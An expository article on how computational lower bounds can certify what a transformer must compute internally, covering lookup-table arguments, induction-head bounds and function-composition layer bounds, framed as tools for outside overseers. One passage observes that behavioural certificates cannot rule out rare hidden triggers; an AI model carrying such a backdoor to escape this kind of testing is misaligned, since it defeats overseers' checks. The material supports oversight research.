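# Using computational lower bounds to certify what a network must compute internally

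## How a lower bound can reveal something about a network's inside

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory, communication or other resources a task requires. One of the main types of result in the field is the lower bound, a proof that every device of a given kind needs at least a stated amount of a resource to do a task. An upper bound shows that a stated amount is enough, or that a particular system has no more than that amount. Computer scientists mostly use lower bounds to show that a machine will fail, but a lower bound is also informative when a machine succeeds. If devices of some kind must be enormous to do a task, and a small device does it, then an observer can infer that the small device is not of that kind without examining its internals.

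This is useful for neural networks because it is hard to learn how they work by inspecting them. An automatic training process sets the billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that a large language model uses to compute its answers. Researchers can read every weight and still not know the network's mechanism, meaning how it computes its outputs. An overseer outside the company that developed the model may not have access to the weights. A certificate is an argument that a network must have some internal property, based on its behaviour, its known size and a lower bound, without inspecting the weights.

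### The form of the argument

Every certificate has the same shape:

1. Behavioural premise: the network does task T, on stated inputs and with a stated accuracy.
2. Resource premise: the network has at most an amount R of some resource.
3. Lower-bound premise: every device that does T with at most R has property P.
4. Conclusion: the network has property P.

The logic is trivial, and all the difficulty is in establishing the premises. Testers have to establish the behavioural premise from a small sample of the possible inputs. The resource premise is an upper bound that usually follows from the network's architecture, but it has to cover everything the system can use, including any calculator the model can call.

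The lower-bound premise comes from a mathematical theorem, usually stated as the contrapositive: any device without P needs more than R to do T. Some of these theorems are conditional bounds, which hold only if an unproved conjecture is true. Others hold only in the limit. For example, a theorem might state that the memory a task requires grows in proportion to the input's length n, without giving the constant of proportionality. If the constant is one thousandth, then at n = 1,000 the task requires only one unit of memory, which every network has. A bound is binding if it rules something out at the sizes and input lengths of an actual model.

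### Transformers

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in each layer it carries a list of numbers for each token's position in the text. The length of that list is the network's width, and the number of bits per number is its precision. A network with a width of 10,000 and a precision of 16 bits carries 160,000 bits at each position in each layer.

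The lists pass through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. In each layer, attention heads first move information between positions. A head compares a short list of numbers from the current position with another short list from each position up to and including the current one. It gives closer matches more weight, then delivers a weighted average of what those positions hold. A layer has many heads, which can gather different information. A small feed-forward network then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the full network turns the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A forward pass is one such run, from the input to one output token.

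To produce a longer text, the system adds the chosen token to the input and runs the network again. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, draw attention to a consequence of this design. Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, and it never moves down. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only by way of a token that the model writes and then reads back. Intermediate text of this sort, which a model writes before it answers, is its chain of thought. The depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another; for one forward pass it is roughly the number of layers, and a chain of thought adds another pass for each token. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the name opaque serial depth to the longest chain of computation that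 passes through no step people can read.)

### Circuits and conversations

Theorists usually prove lower bounds about transformers by comparing the transformer with a simpler object that they already understand. Most of these proofs use one of two such objects.

A Boolean circuit consists of gates connected by wires, with no loops. Each input is a 0 or a 1, each gate computes a simple function of the bits it receives, such as AND, OR or NOT, and the last gates output the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. With one processor per gate, the running time would be proportional to the depth, so depth measures the part of a computation that extra parallel hardware cannot shorten. A network's forward pass on an input of fixed length, at fixed precision, can be written as a circuit. If no circuit of that size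 and depth can compute a function, the forward pass can't compute it either.

A simple bound shows how such proofs work. Suppose every gate has at most two incoming wires. The output of a gate at depth 1 depends on at most two input bits, at depth 2 on at most four, and at depth d on at most 2^d. A task whose answer depends on every one of a million bits therefore needs a depth of at least 20, however many gates there are. More ambitious depth bounds must also limit the circuit's size because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, a circuit that stores the correct output for every possible n-bit input can compute any function at a depth of about n, though its size grows exponentially with n.

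Communication complexity measures how many bits two parties, usually called Alice and Bob, must exchange to compute a function when each holds only part of the input. Suppose each holds a string of n bits, only Alice may send a message, and Bob must say whether the two strings are equal. Alice might hold any of 2^n strings. If all her messages are shorter than n bits, there are fewer than 2^n possible messages, so she must send the same message for two different strings. If Bob holds one of those two strings, he receives the same message whether Alice holds that string or the other one, so he gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one. Alice therefore needs at least n bits.

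That proof assumes that Bob never errs. If Alice and Bob share random bits and Bob may be wrong about once in a thousand times, ten bits are enough for strings of any length. Alice uses the shared bits to pick ten random subsets of positions in her string and reports whether each contains an odd or even number of 1s, and Bob checks her reports against the same positions in his own string. A behavioural premise therefore has to state an accuracy.

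To apply communication complexity to a transformer, we give some tokens to Alice and the rest to Bob, then count the bits that can pass between them. Each attention head gives a position one vector of fixed length and precision, so the number of bits a layer can bring to that position is at most the number of heads times the vector's length times the bits per entry. Proofs about copying text use the INDEX problem, in which Alice holds a string and Bob must name the bit at a position that only he knows.

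### Four strengths of conclusion

The property P can be almost anything, and certificates differ a great deal in how much they reveal. Four strengths of conclusion are worth keeping apart:

- *A mechanism is excluded.* The network does not compute its answers in one particular way. Every other way remains possible.
- *A number of sequential steps is forced.* The million-bit task above is an example: at least twenty gates must act one after another, whatever each of them computes.
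- *Certain information must be present at a certain point.* In the equality problem, no two strings may share a message, so anyone who has Alice's codebook can recover her whole string from what she sends. If some location in a network plays the part of that message, the string is there in some encoding.
- *One algorithm is forced.* Every device within the resource limit that does the task carries out the same procedure.

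Results about how many steps a network must take and results about what information it must store do not imply each other. A network can also store information that it doesn't use on most inputs. An overseer could learn how the network does its task only from a proof that it must use a particular algorithm. Such proofs are hard to find because a programmer can usually rearrange a procedure so that it gives the same outputs with about the same amount of computation.

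### The lookup table

The oldest certificate rules out a crude mechanism, a table that stores an answer for every possible input. It comes from a philosophical dispute over the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) traces the first, casual mention of the table to the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956 and credits the philosopher Ned Block with the first thorough analysis.

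Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough to type in an hour, so he supposes that a team goes through them and records every string that reads as a conversation in which one party talks sense. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine picks at random a recorded string that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence, and so on for an hour. The replies are sensible whatever the interrogator types, but Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people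 often present this thought experiment, now called "Blockhead", as a decisive objection to the test.

Block raised the problem of size himself. An old estimate puts the number of grammatical twenty-word English sentences at about 10^30. If 10^15 of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the tape must hold 10^1500 strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That seems right for his purpose, but it doesn't help someone who suspects that an actual network is a lookup table.

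Block also considered an opponent who amends the definition to require that the system avoid exponential growth in its resources. He answered that this opponent has already conceded that the inside matters. A certificate builds on that concession by using a network's size, which is a fact about its inside that an outsider can often learn.

In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following a book of instructions. Conversation is a poor task for exact counting, since nobody can specify what makes a reply sensible. Levesque's (2009) response to Searle, *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, uses arithmetic instead. In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers. The room's Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections,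 down to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter that matches the first number, the section that matches the second, and so on through the list, then copies out the total printed there.

Each number can take 10^10 values, so Book A has (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Levesque compares this with a universe of about 10^100 atoms, each of which would have to hold 10^100 totals. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store far less, only 1.6 × 10^13 bits. The table below gives the size of a literal lookup table for several addition tasks, using just enough bits to write down each answer.

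| Task | Entries | Bits in the table | Share of a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 5-digit numbers | 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^11 | about 1% |
| Two 6-digit numbers | 10^12 | 2.1 × 10^13 | about 130% |
| Two 10-digit numbers | 10^20 | 3.5 × 10^21 | 220 million times over |
| Twenty 10-digit numbers | 10^200 | 3.8 × 10^201 | about 2 × 10^188 times over |

The bound starts to rule out a lookup table at around six digits. Near that threshold, small reductions in the table's size matter. Since a + b equals b + a, a device that stores each pair once needs half the entries, and the six-digit table then just fits. For twenty numbers, no such reduction is enough. Sorting the list first cuts the number of entries by a factor of at most 20!, or about 2 × 10^18, which still leaves more than 10^181.

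The three premises are now in place, except that a table need not be complete. A trillion-parameter model could store about 4 × 10^11 of the totals and fail on every other list. Levesque deals with a partial table of 10^20 entries by noting that a randomly chosen list has essentially no chance of being in it.

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quantifies how well a random sample supports a claim about all inputs. If a system is right on fewer than half of all possible inputs, the probability that it scores above 75% on k randomly drawn inputs is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred inputs and 1 in 10^27 for a thousand. So a thousand random lists of twenty numbers, with mostly correct totals, would establish the behavioural premise well enough to exclude the table. The tester must draw the lists independently of anything the system's makers could have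 prepared for. Shieber compares a test without this independence to a "cooked demo".

Testing a network on random lists shows roughly how often it adds correctly, but cannot rule out rare errors. A network that adds correctly except when the first number on the list is 0000000007 errs on one list in ten billion, so a test of a thousand random lists will almost certainly miss the error. The certificate therefore gives an overseer no assurance that the network is free of hidden triggers.

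Shieber's own argument concerned Block's conversation machine, which looks up its replies in a table. He estimated how many bits the accessible universe could store by dividing its volume by the smallest region that could hold one bit, and rounded up generously to 10^200. The length of conversation a table can cover grows only with the logarithm of its storage, so a table of that size could cover about 670 bits. At roughly one bit per character of English, that is some 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would rise only to about 800 words. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also allowed for the time signals take to cross such a store, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, or to 5.6 seconds for a store one mile in radius with a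 terabit in each cubic centimetre. The same logarithmic formula gives a trillion-parameter model a limit of 44 bits, or nine words.

These figures are weaker evidence than the count for addition because they assume that the judge's remarks could be anything possible in English. In practice, some questions are much more common than others, so a table of common exchanges would keep an incurious judge convinced for more than nine words. Shieber's calculation defeats Block's particular argument against the Turing test, but he leaves open whether passing the test is enough for intelligence.

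### What may stand in the table's place

The counting argument works because tables are a narrow class of device. Every table for Levesque's task needs 10^200 entries, while a general device for the same task can be tiny. Proving a lower bound for all programs is much harder. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) agrees that the conversation table could not fit inside the observable universe. He then considers a far stronger speculation, that every program able to pass the Turing test would need resources exponential in the test's length. He knows of no compelling evidence for it and sees little hope of a proof, since mathematicians have not even proved P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved efficiently.

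Aaronson also reports that several critics have replied to Searle that a compact program that passed the test would have to contain representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, since nothing else could explain its compactness. He finds the reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. In the form set out above, it is a certificate with a very rich property P, but no theorem supports its lower-bound premise. Block had already described a computer that poses a problem for this argument. It calculates the paths of all the elementary particles in a person's body and types whatever that person would have typed. It stores no conversations, and its program need not grow with the length of the test. Block doubted that it would be intelligent and acknowledged that it might be physically impossible.

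The word "table" also needs care. McDermott argues that automatic program transformation could in principle turn a model of a mind into a giant table, as an "optimized" version of the same program, and that we should grant the table whatever mental states we grant the original. His argument concerns minds, but it shows how unclear the line between looking up and working out becomes when people draw it by intuition. The counting argument avoids this difficulty by defining a table by its size, with one stored answer for each input, so it rules out only tables of that kind and not subtler forms of lookup.

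Levesque describes several methods of addition that the certificate would not exclude. His Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures, which work through the columns from right to left and carry. Book C goes with a device that stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, which the reader applies repeatedly down the list. Levesque regards this as ordinary addition in base 10^10. Book C is too big for a trillion-parameter model, but by the figures above, a version that stores the sums of all pairs of five-digit numbers would take up about 1% of one. The certificate would therefore not exclude a network that relies on ten billion memorized sums and a short carrying routine.

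Levesque goes further and claims that once the table is ruled out, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, operate on the pieces and combine the results, and that any general procedure of this sort deserves to be called addition. He argues for this but does not prove it. Even if he is right, very different procedures can count as the same operation. His own example is multiplication, where the method children learn takes on the order of n^2 steps for n-digit numbers and a quite different one from 1962 takes about n^1.58. An overseer cannot tell from the figure of 10^200 which procedure a particular network uses, or whether it uses the same one on every list.

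## Copying from earlier text: why one small layer is not enough

The lookup-table certificate uses only a network's total size. A lower bound that also uses the transformer's architecture can constrain how information moves between positions, and the simplest such bound concerns copying. In the induction heads task, a network reads a sequence of tokens, finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token, and outputs the token that followed it. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example string baebcabebdea. The final a occurs twice earlier, followed first by e and then by b, so the correct output is b. Language models do something like this when they complete a name that appeared earlier in a text.

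Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer must be very large to do this task on long inputs, whereas a small two-layer transformer can do it.

### The proof for one layer

The proof relies on the INDEX problem. Alice holds a string of k bits and sends one message to Bob, who must then name the bit at a position i that only he knows. Because Alice doesn't know i, she needs to send k bits, for the same reason as in the equality problem. If her messages were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them at any position where they differ.

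Suppose a one-layer transformer solves the induction heads task with just three symbols: 0, 1 and ?. Alice and Bob can use it to solve INDEX. They take turns writing tokens, starting with Bob, until each has written k tokens. They then add a ? at the end, so the input has n = 2k + 1 tokens. Alice's tokens are her k bits. Bob writes ? on his i-th turn and 0 on all the others. If Alice holds 1011 and Bob holds i = 3, the input is 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?. The only earlier ? comes just before Alice's third bit, so the network outputs that bit at the final ?.

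Bob can't simply run the network, because he doesn't know Alice's tokens. But he needs very little from her. At the last position, each attention head gives every position a positive weight and returns the weighted average of the vectors it finds there. In the first layer, the weight and the vector at a position depend only on the token at that position, its place in the sequence, and the final token, which is always ?. Alice can therefore add up the weighted vectors over her own positions, which gives a vector S, and the weights, which gives a number W. Bob does the same for all the remaining positions and gets S′ and W′. The head's output is

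(S + S′) / (W + W′).

For each head, Alice sends the average S/W and the logarithm of W. Bob recovers S and W, computes the head's output, and runs the rest of the network.

Let h be the number of heads, m the number of entries in each head's vector, and p the precision in bits. Sanford and colleagues show that if Alice rounds her numbers to 3p binary places, Bob's result is off by at most 2^(−p), which by their definition of p-bit precision never changes the network's answer. Her message thus has at most C × h × m × p bits for some constant C. Since it must have at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits,

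h × m × p ≥ (n − 1) / (2C).

Bob can do any amount of work after the attention step, so the theorem holds however large the feed-forward network is. It does need the limit on precision, since a single number with unlimited digits could carry Alice's whole string. (For the related task of composing two functions, *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) drops this limit and restricts the feed-forward network instead.)

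Unlike the equality problem, INDEX still requires a long message when Bob can make occasional errors. If Bob is right a fraction 1 − ε of the time on random strings and positions, Alice's message needs at least (1 − H(ε)) × k bits, where H(ε) = −ε log2 ε − (1 − ε) log2(1 − ε) is the uncertainty that remains about a bit when someone guesses it with error rate ε. This lower bound is 92% of k at 99% accuracy and 53% of k at 90% accuracy. A tester can therefore establish the behavioural premise by measuring average accuracy on random inputs, without having to rule out rare failures.

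### Two small layers are enough

The argument fails at the second layer. By then the lists at Alice's positions contain information about Bob's tokens, so she can't compute her sums alone.

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes a two-layer mechanism with one head in each layer. The first head copies each token into the list at the next position. In baebcabebdea, the lists for the e at position 3 and the b at position 7 then both show that the previous token was a. The second head compares the final a with these records and attends to the positions that match. It gives later positions slightly more weight, so it selects position 7 and outputs b.

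Hampe and colleagues work out the details for dictionary lookup, a closely related task in which the input is a list of key–value pairs followed by one key to look up. Their network has one head per layer and carries only seven numbers at each position. It represents the j-th of N tokens as the point at angle 2πj/N on a circle. The dot product of two such points is 1 if the tokens are the same and at most 1 − 1/N^2 if they differ, so precision proportional to log N is enough to tell them apart. At the position of each value, the first head returns the average of the value and its key. The feed-forward network doubles this average and subtracts the value, which leaves the key. The second head then finds the value whose stored key matches the last token.

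For these tasks, the size of a two-layer network needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length, while a one-layer network must grow at least in proportion to the length. The two-layer constructions assume that the network is given each token's position. When positions are not given, *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses a third layer, because the first layer has to compute them.

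### What researchers found inside trained models

A team at Anthropic had found this two-step mechanism in 2021, three years before the theorem, by analyzing small transformers that had no feed-forward networks. They called the second head an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed up in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by looking for such heads in 34 transformers over the course of training. They showed each model a sequence of random tokens twice and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence and made that token a more likely output. Random tokens are a good test because a model cannot predict them from what it has learned about ordinary text.

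In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models never developed induction heads and showed little of that improvement. Small models without feed-forward networks lost almost all of this ability when their induction heads were disabled. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of the ability was only correlational.

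Later work has located such heads in specific models. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, *Talking Heads* (2024) examines a head in layer 4 that copies the previous token and passes the result to an induction head in layer 5. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) surveys the 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and finds one with an induction score of 0.94 that does very little on ordinary text. The two-head account is also a simplification, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) aimed to measure how much of GPT-2's copying comes from the minimal pair and how much from more complex interactions.

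### Which parts the theorem forces

Olsson and colleagues explain why their mechanism needs two layers. In the first layer, the list at the b in "ab" contains nothing about the a before it, so a head that looks for matches cannot single out that b. Hampe and colleagues use a different method that works in one layer. Their network's single head copies the entire input to the last position, where feed-forward layers do the lookup. The network needs a width of 2N + 2 for a vocabulary of N tokens. The theorem is useful because it shows that every one-layer method, including this one, needs a product h × m × p that grows in proportion to n.

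To apply the theorem to a network with many layers, suppose that no head uses the output of an earlier head. Then all the heads could run in parallel in one layer without changing the result, and the theorem would apply to them together. So if a network does the task on inputs too long for its heads to handle in parallel, some head must use the output of an earlier one. This is the second of the four strengths of conclusion, a forced number of sequential steps, because information must move between positions at least twice, with the second move depending on the first.

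The theorem does not imply the Anthropic team's other findings, including the existence of a head that copies the previous token. In a network that stores position numbers in its lists, as GPT-2 does, the first head could find the earlier a and bring its position number to the final token. The second head could then fetch whatever stands one place further on. This algorithm also takes two small layers and gives the same outputs. An overseer who saw only the outputs could not tell which of the two algorithms the network used, or whether it spread the work over dozens of heads. The theorem also does not establish the wider role of induction heads in large models. Olsson and colleagues had to look inside a 13-billion-parameter model to find heads that copy random text and also match words with their translations.

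The resource premise must also describe the architecture. In one experiment, Olsson and colleagues mixed the vector a head uses to match each position with the one from the position before it. One-layer models with this change learned to use earlier text. This does not contradict the theorem, because the change makes the weights at Alice's positions depend on Bob's tokens, so she can no longer compute her sums alone. An overseer who knew the number of layers, heads and bits but not about this change would draw a false conclusion.

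### Whether the bound binds

The constant C comes from the appendix to the proof. Alice sends each number with 3p bits after the binary point and, since the entries can be as large as 2^p, about p bits before it, so C is about 4.

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each head delivers 64 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one layer gives h × m × p = 12 × 64 × 16 = 12,288, and Alice's message can have up to 4 × 12,288 = 49,152 bits. An input of n tokens contains (n − 1)/2 of Alice's bits, so the theorem excludes a single layer of this size only when n is greater than 2 × 49,152 + 1 = 98,305. (Two details hardly matter here. Sending log W adds one number per head, which raises the limit by less than 2%. And in the original statement m is the network's full width, 768, but Alice only has to send the 64 numbers that each head averages, since Bob can do the expansion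 to 768 himself.)

GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens. At that length Alice has about 511 bits to send, and the message can hold 96 times that many. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that GPT-2 needs two layers to copy text within that limit. GPT-2 does have induction heads, but researchers know this from examining its internals.

A larger vocabulary improves the bound because each of Alice's tokens can carry more information. Hampe and colleagues use this for dictionary lookup, where Alice holds N values from a vocabulary of N tokens and must send N log2 N bits. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, or 15.6 bits per token. The table applies the same reasoning to copying, with C = 4 throughout. Its last two rows describe a hypothetical larger model with width 10,000, 100 layers and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, or 17 bits per token.

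| Heads working side by side | Longest message (bits) | Excluded beyond, with three symbols | Excluded beyond, with the full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 layer | 49,152 | 98,305 tokens | about 6,300 tokens |
| All 12 GPT-2 layers | 589,824 | 1.2 million tokens | about 75,500 tokens |
| One layer of width 10,000 | 640,000 | 1.3 million tokens | about 75,300 tokens |
| 100 layers of width 10,000 | 64 million | 128 million tokens | about 7.5 million tokens |

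Many current models accept more than 75,300 tokens, so the bound in the third row could apply to them. But it would show only that the heads in one layer can't do the copying by themselves, which nobody would have expected them to do in a model with a hundred layers. Showing that some heads build on the output of others would be more informative, but that requires the fourth row, and the model would have to copy reliably across 7.5 million tokens. The theorem explains why the two-layer mechanism needs so many fewer resources, but it is of little use for certifying what an actual model computes.

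### How the result changes with the encoding

Small changes to the input can remove the need for a second layer. Hampe and colleagues compare two ways of presenting a dictionary. When each key and its value arrive at separate, consecutive positions, a one-layer network needs h × m × p to be at least (1/3) N log2 N. When they arrive together at one position, a single head with a width of four is enough, because the network doesn't have to move the value next to its key. Behavioural tests must therefore account for how the model divides text into tokens, since success at lookup is not evidence of depth if a key and its value form a single token.

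Their training experiments agree with this division. One-layer networks of width 16 and 32 learned to look up entries in dictionaries of 100 pairs with more than 99% accuracy when keys and values were together. When they were apart, the best one-layer network reached only about 22% on dictionaries of ten pairs from a vocabulary of 20, where picking one of the ten listed values at random would score about 15%. The lower bound cannot explain this failure. For a vocabulary of 20 it only requires a product of 29, which a single head of width four exceeds at 8 bits of precision. These networks were narrower than the known one-layer construction, which would need a width of 42, and training may also fail to find solutions that exist. In practice a single layer seems to fail on much smaller problems than the theorem rules out, but an overseer cannot treat that observation as a proof.

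### Matching longer passages

An ordinary induction head matches one token, while a k-th order induction head finds earlier places where the preceding k tokens are the same as the last k tokens of the input. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can match long passages with few heads and few layers.

Two constructions work without feed-forward networks or layer normalization (a step that rescales each list of numbers to a standard size). One has two layers, with k heads in the first layer that each look back a different distance. The other has one head per layer and a number of layers that grows with log k, since every layer doubles the stretch of text that a position has information about. With layer normalization, three layers with one head each are enough for every k. The first head adds up the preceding tokens with weights 2, 4,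 8 and so on, which packs the passage into one list, much as binary digits make up a number. A later head compares the packed passages. This requires about one more bit of precision for every extra token in the passage. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces the number of layers to two.

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues also prove a lower bound for one-layer transformers that estimate the frequency of the next token after each three-token passage. To keep the error below 1/(3T) on inputs of length T, such a transformer must satisfy 2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3, where p is the number of bits of precision, H the number of heads and d the width. For one GPT-2 layer at 16 bits, the bound rules out this accuracy only on inputs longer than about 38,000 tokens, again far more than GPT-2 accepts.

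Their bounds for deeper networks have a different weakness. For instance, they prove that a two-layer network without layer normalization needs at least k − 2 heads in its first layer to form a k-th order induction head, but the proof assumes that the first layer's heads choose where to attend by position alone. In their experiments, trained networks roughly met this condition for k = 1 and met it less consistently for larger k. An overseer would have to inspect the network's internals to check the assumption before using the bound, and the certificate was meant to avoid that inspection.

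### Counting heads

A bound from September 2026 has no unknown constant and applies at very short lengths. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove that a single layer of attention with k heads and no feed-forward network can compute whether a string of k bits contains an odd number of 1s, but cannot do this for k + 1 bits at any width or precision.

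The impossibility proof starts from the fact that the network's decision depends on the sign of a sum of k fractions, one per head. Each numerator and denominator is a sum of terms that depend on at most one input bit, and the denominators are always positive. Multiplying through by all the denominators therefore keeps the sign and gives a polynomial in which every term is a product of k factors, so each term ignores at least one of the k + 1 bits. The proof then adds up the polynomial's values over all possible inputs, with a plus sign for inputs that have an even number of 1s and a minus sign for the others. The total is zero, because flipping a bit that a term ignores reverses the sign in front of the term without changing its value. But if the network were always right, no input would contribute a negative amount and some would contribute a positive one, so the total could not be zero.

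The same argument applies to m-hop induction, a longer version of the copying task. The network jumps from the current token to the one that followed its last earlier occurrence, then repeats the jump from there, for m jumps in all. A single attention layer needs at least m heads to do this. In the ordinary task m is 1, so the bound is only one head.

This bound applies even to short inputs, since 12 heads cannot determine whether 13 bits contain an odd number of 1s. But it covers only networks with no feed-forward step, and actual language models have one. If a head outputs the average of the 13 bits, a modest feed-forward network can compute the answer from it. The theorem of Sanford and colleagues allows any feed-forward network, but it only rules anything out for inputs longer than GPT-2 can take.

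Two-hop induction is closely related to composing two functions, and it raises the question of whether some tasks need three or more layers. Alice and Bob's method does not extend directly to that question, because they can simulate one small layer of attention with a short conversation, but not, in general, two. For every equal division of N input bits between them, *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) constructs a two-layer transformer whose width and precision grow only with log N, but whose output they cannot compute without exchanging at least N/2 bits.

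## Composing functions: how many layers are forced

Theorists studying tasks that may need many layers mostly use function composition, in which a network must apply one function to the result of another. *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) illustrates it with the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year a certain singer was born. One function, g, maps singers to birth years, and another, f, maps years to prizewinners. For Freddie Mercury, g gives 1946, and f(1946) is Percy Bridgman. Each application of a function is called a hop, so this is a two-hop question, and 1946 is its intermediate answer.

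In the theorems, the prompt lists both functions entry by entry, and the network must handle any functions listed there. A language model that answers the question about Mercury usually relies on facts stored in its weights instead.

### One layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single layer cannot compose functions on a large domain. If the layer has H heads, each head delivers d numbers, and each number has p bits, then it fails whenever the domain has n elements and

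H × (d + 1) × p < n log2 n.

The proof uses three people, Faye, Grace and Xavier, who all know x. Only Faye knows f, and only Grace knows g. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other, and Xavier must name f(g(x)). Grace may send as much as she likes, so she sends g(x). Faye doesn't know g(x), so her message has to work for every value it might take. There are n^n functions from an n-element domain to itself, and it takes n log2 n bits to tell them apart. If Faye sends fewer bits, two functions share a message, as in the INDEX problem, and Xavier cannot choose between them when g(x) is an element where they differ.

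A one-layer transformer would let the three do better than this. As in the copying proof, each person can compute their own tokens' share of a head's weighted average. For each head, Faye sends d numbers for her share of the weighted sum and one for her share of the total weight, a total of H(d + 1)p bits across all heads.

The theorem also guarantees that if Faye is R bits short of n log2 n, the layer errs on at least a fraction R/(3n log2 n) of random functions and queries. This lower bound never exceeds one third.

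A layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 at 16 bits is a standard configuration for a language model. For this layer, Faye's message has 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits, which n log2 n exceeds once the domain has about 5,300 elements. Many current models accept prompts long enough for two tables of that size. With 10,000 elements, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 17%. (The inequality from which Peng and colleagues derive their formula gives about 43% at that size.) A tester who measured 85% accuracy on random tables of 10,000 entries could conclude that no single layer of this size had produced the answers.

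These figures assume that p covers the precision of the sums Faye sends. If rounding them safely takes four times as many bits, as in the copying proof, the threshold rises to about 18,600 elements.

### A chain of functions

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first lower bound for multi-layer Transformers that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Their task chains L functions, z1 to zL, starting with i1 = z1(i0) for a given value i0. Each later step also uses one part of a query w, so i2 = z2(w1, i1), i3 = z3(w2, i2), and so on up to the answer iL. The prompt lists the functions from zL to z1, then i0, then the whole query in the last token.

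A small network with L + 1 layers can do this at the last position. Its first layer fetches i0 from the token before. The second looks up i1 in the table for z1, the third looks up i2 in the table for z2, and layer L + 1 finds the answer. The theorem says that one layer fewer is not enough for a small network. For L up to roughly log log n, a decoder (a transformer whose positions attend only to themselves and earlier positions, as in nearly all language models) cannot do the task with L layers if

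H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt.

The Alice and Bob method fails at the second layer, so Chen and colleagues use a new model, autoregressive communication. They give each function to a different player and order the players as their functions appear in the prompt. Each layer corresponds to one round of messages, called an epoch. In every epoch, each player sends everything it knows to all players earlier in the prompt, and each of them replies with at most 2Hdp bits for every token the sender holds. The sender keeps the replies, but the players who replied forget what they received.

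They forget because an earlier position in a decoder never attends to a later one, so its list of numbers never contains information about later tokens. A question from a later position changes only the weights in that later position's average.

This is also why computing results early can't eliminate a layer. The positions that hold z1 could look up their values in z2 during the first layer, but they have no access to w1, which comes later in the prompt. They would have to compute a result for every possible w1, and Chen and colleagues allow so many values of w1 that the results don't fit in the messages.

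To prove that no cleverer plan works, they divide the players into an early group and a late group and keep a set of possible inputs for each. The two sets form an indistinguishable decomposition at stage ℓ if the late players, whichever of their inputs they hold, receive the same messages in the first ℓ epochs for every input in the early group's set. The proof then moves one player at a time, player ℓ, from the early group to the late group:

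1. It restricts the early group's set so that player ℓ's function can vary independently of the functions held by players still earlier in the prompt.
2. It fixes the messages that the other late players receive in the next epoch. These players cannot yet tell which function player ℓ holds, so their questions are the same in every case. The players who answer have forgotten anything player ℓ told them. Their replies therefore don't depend on player ℓ's function, and the proof can keep a large set of early inputs that all produce the same replies.
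3. It fixes the messages to player ℓ in a similar way.

At the end, only the player who holds zL remains in the early group. The last player receives the same messages for every zL still in the set, so it gives the same answer for all of them. But the set is still large enough to contain two functions that differ at a point the chain can reach, so the answer is wrong for at least one of them.

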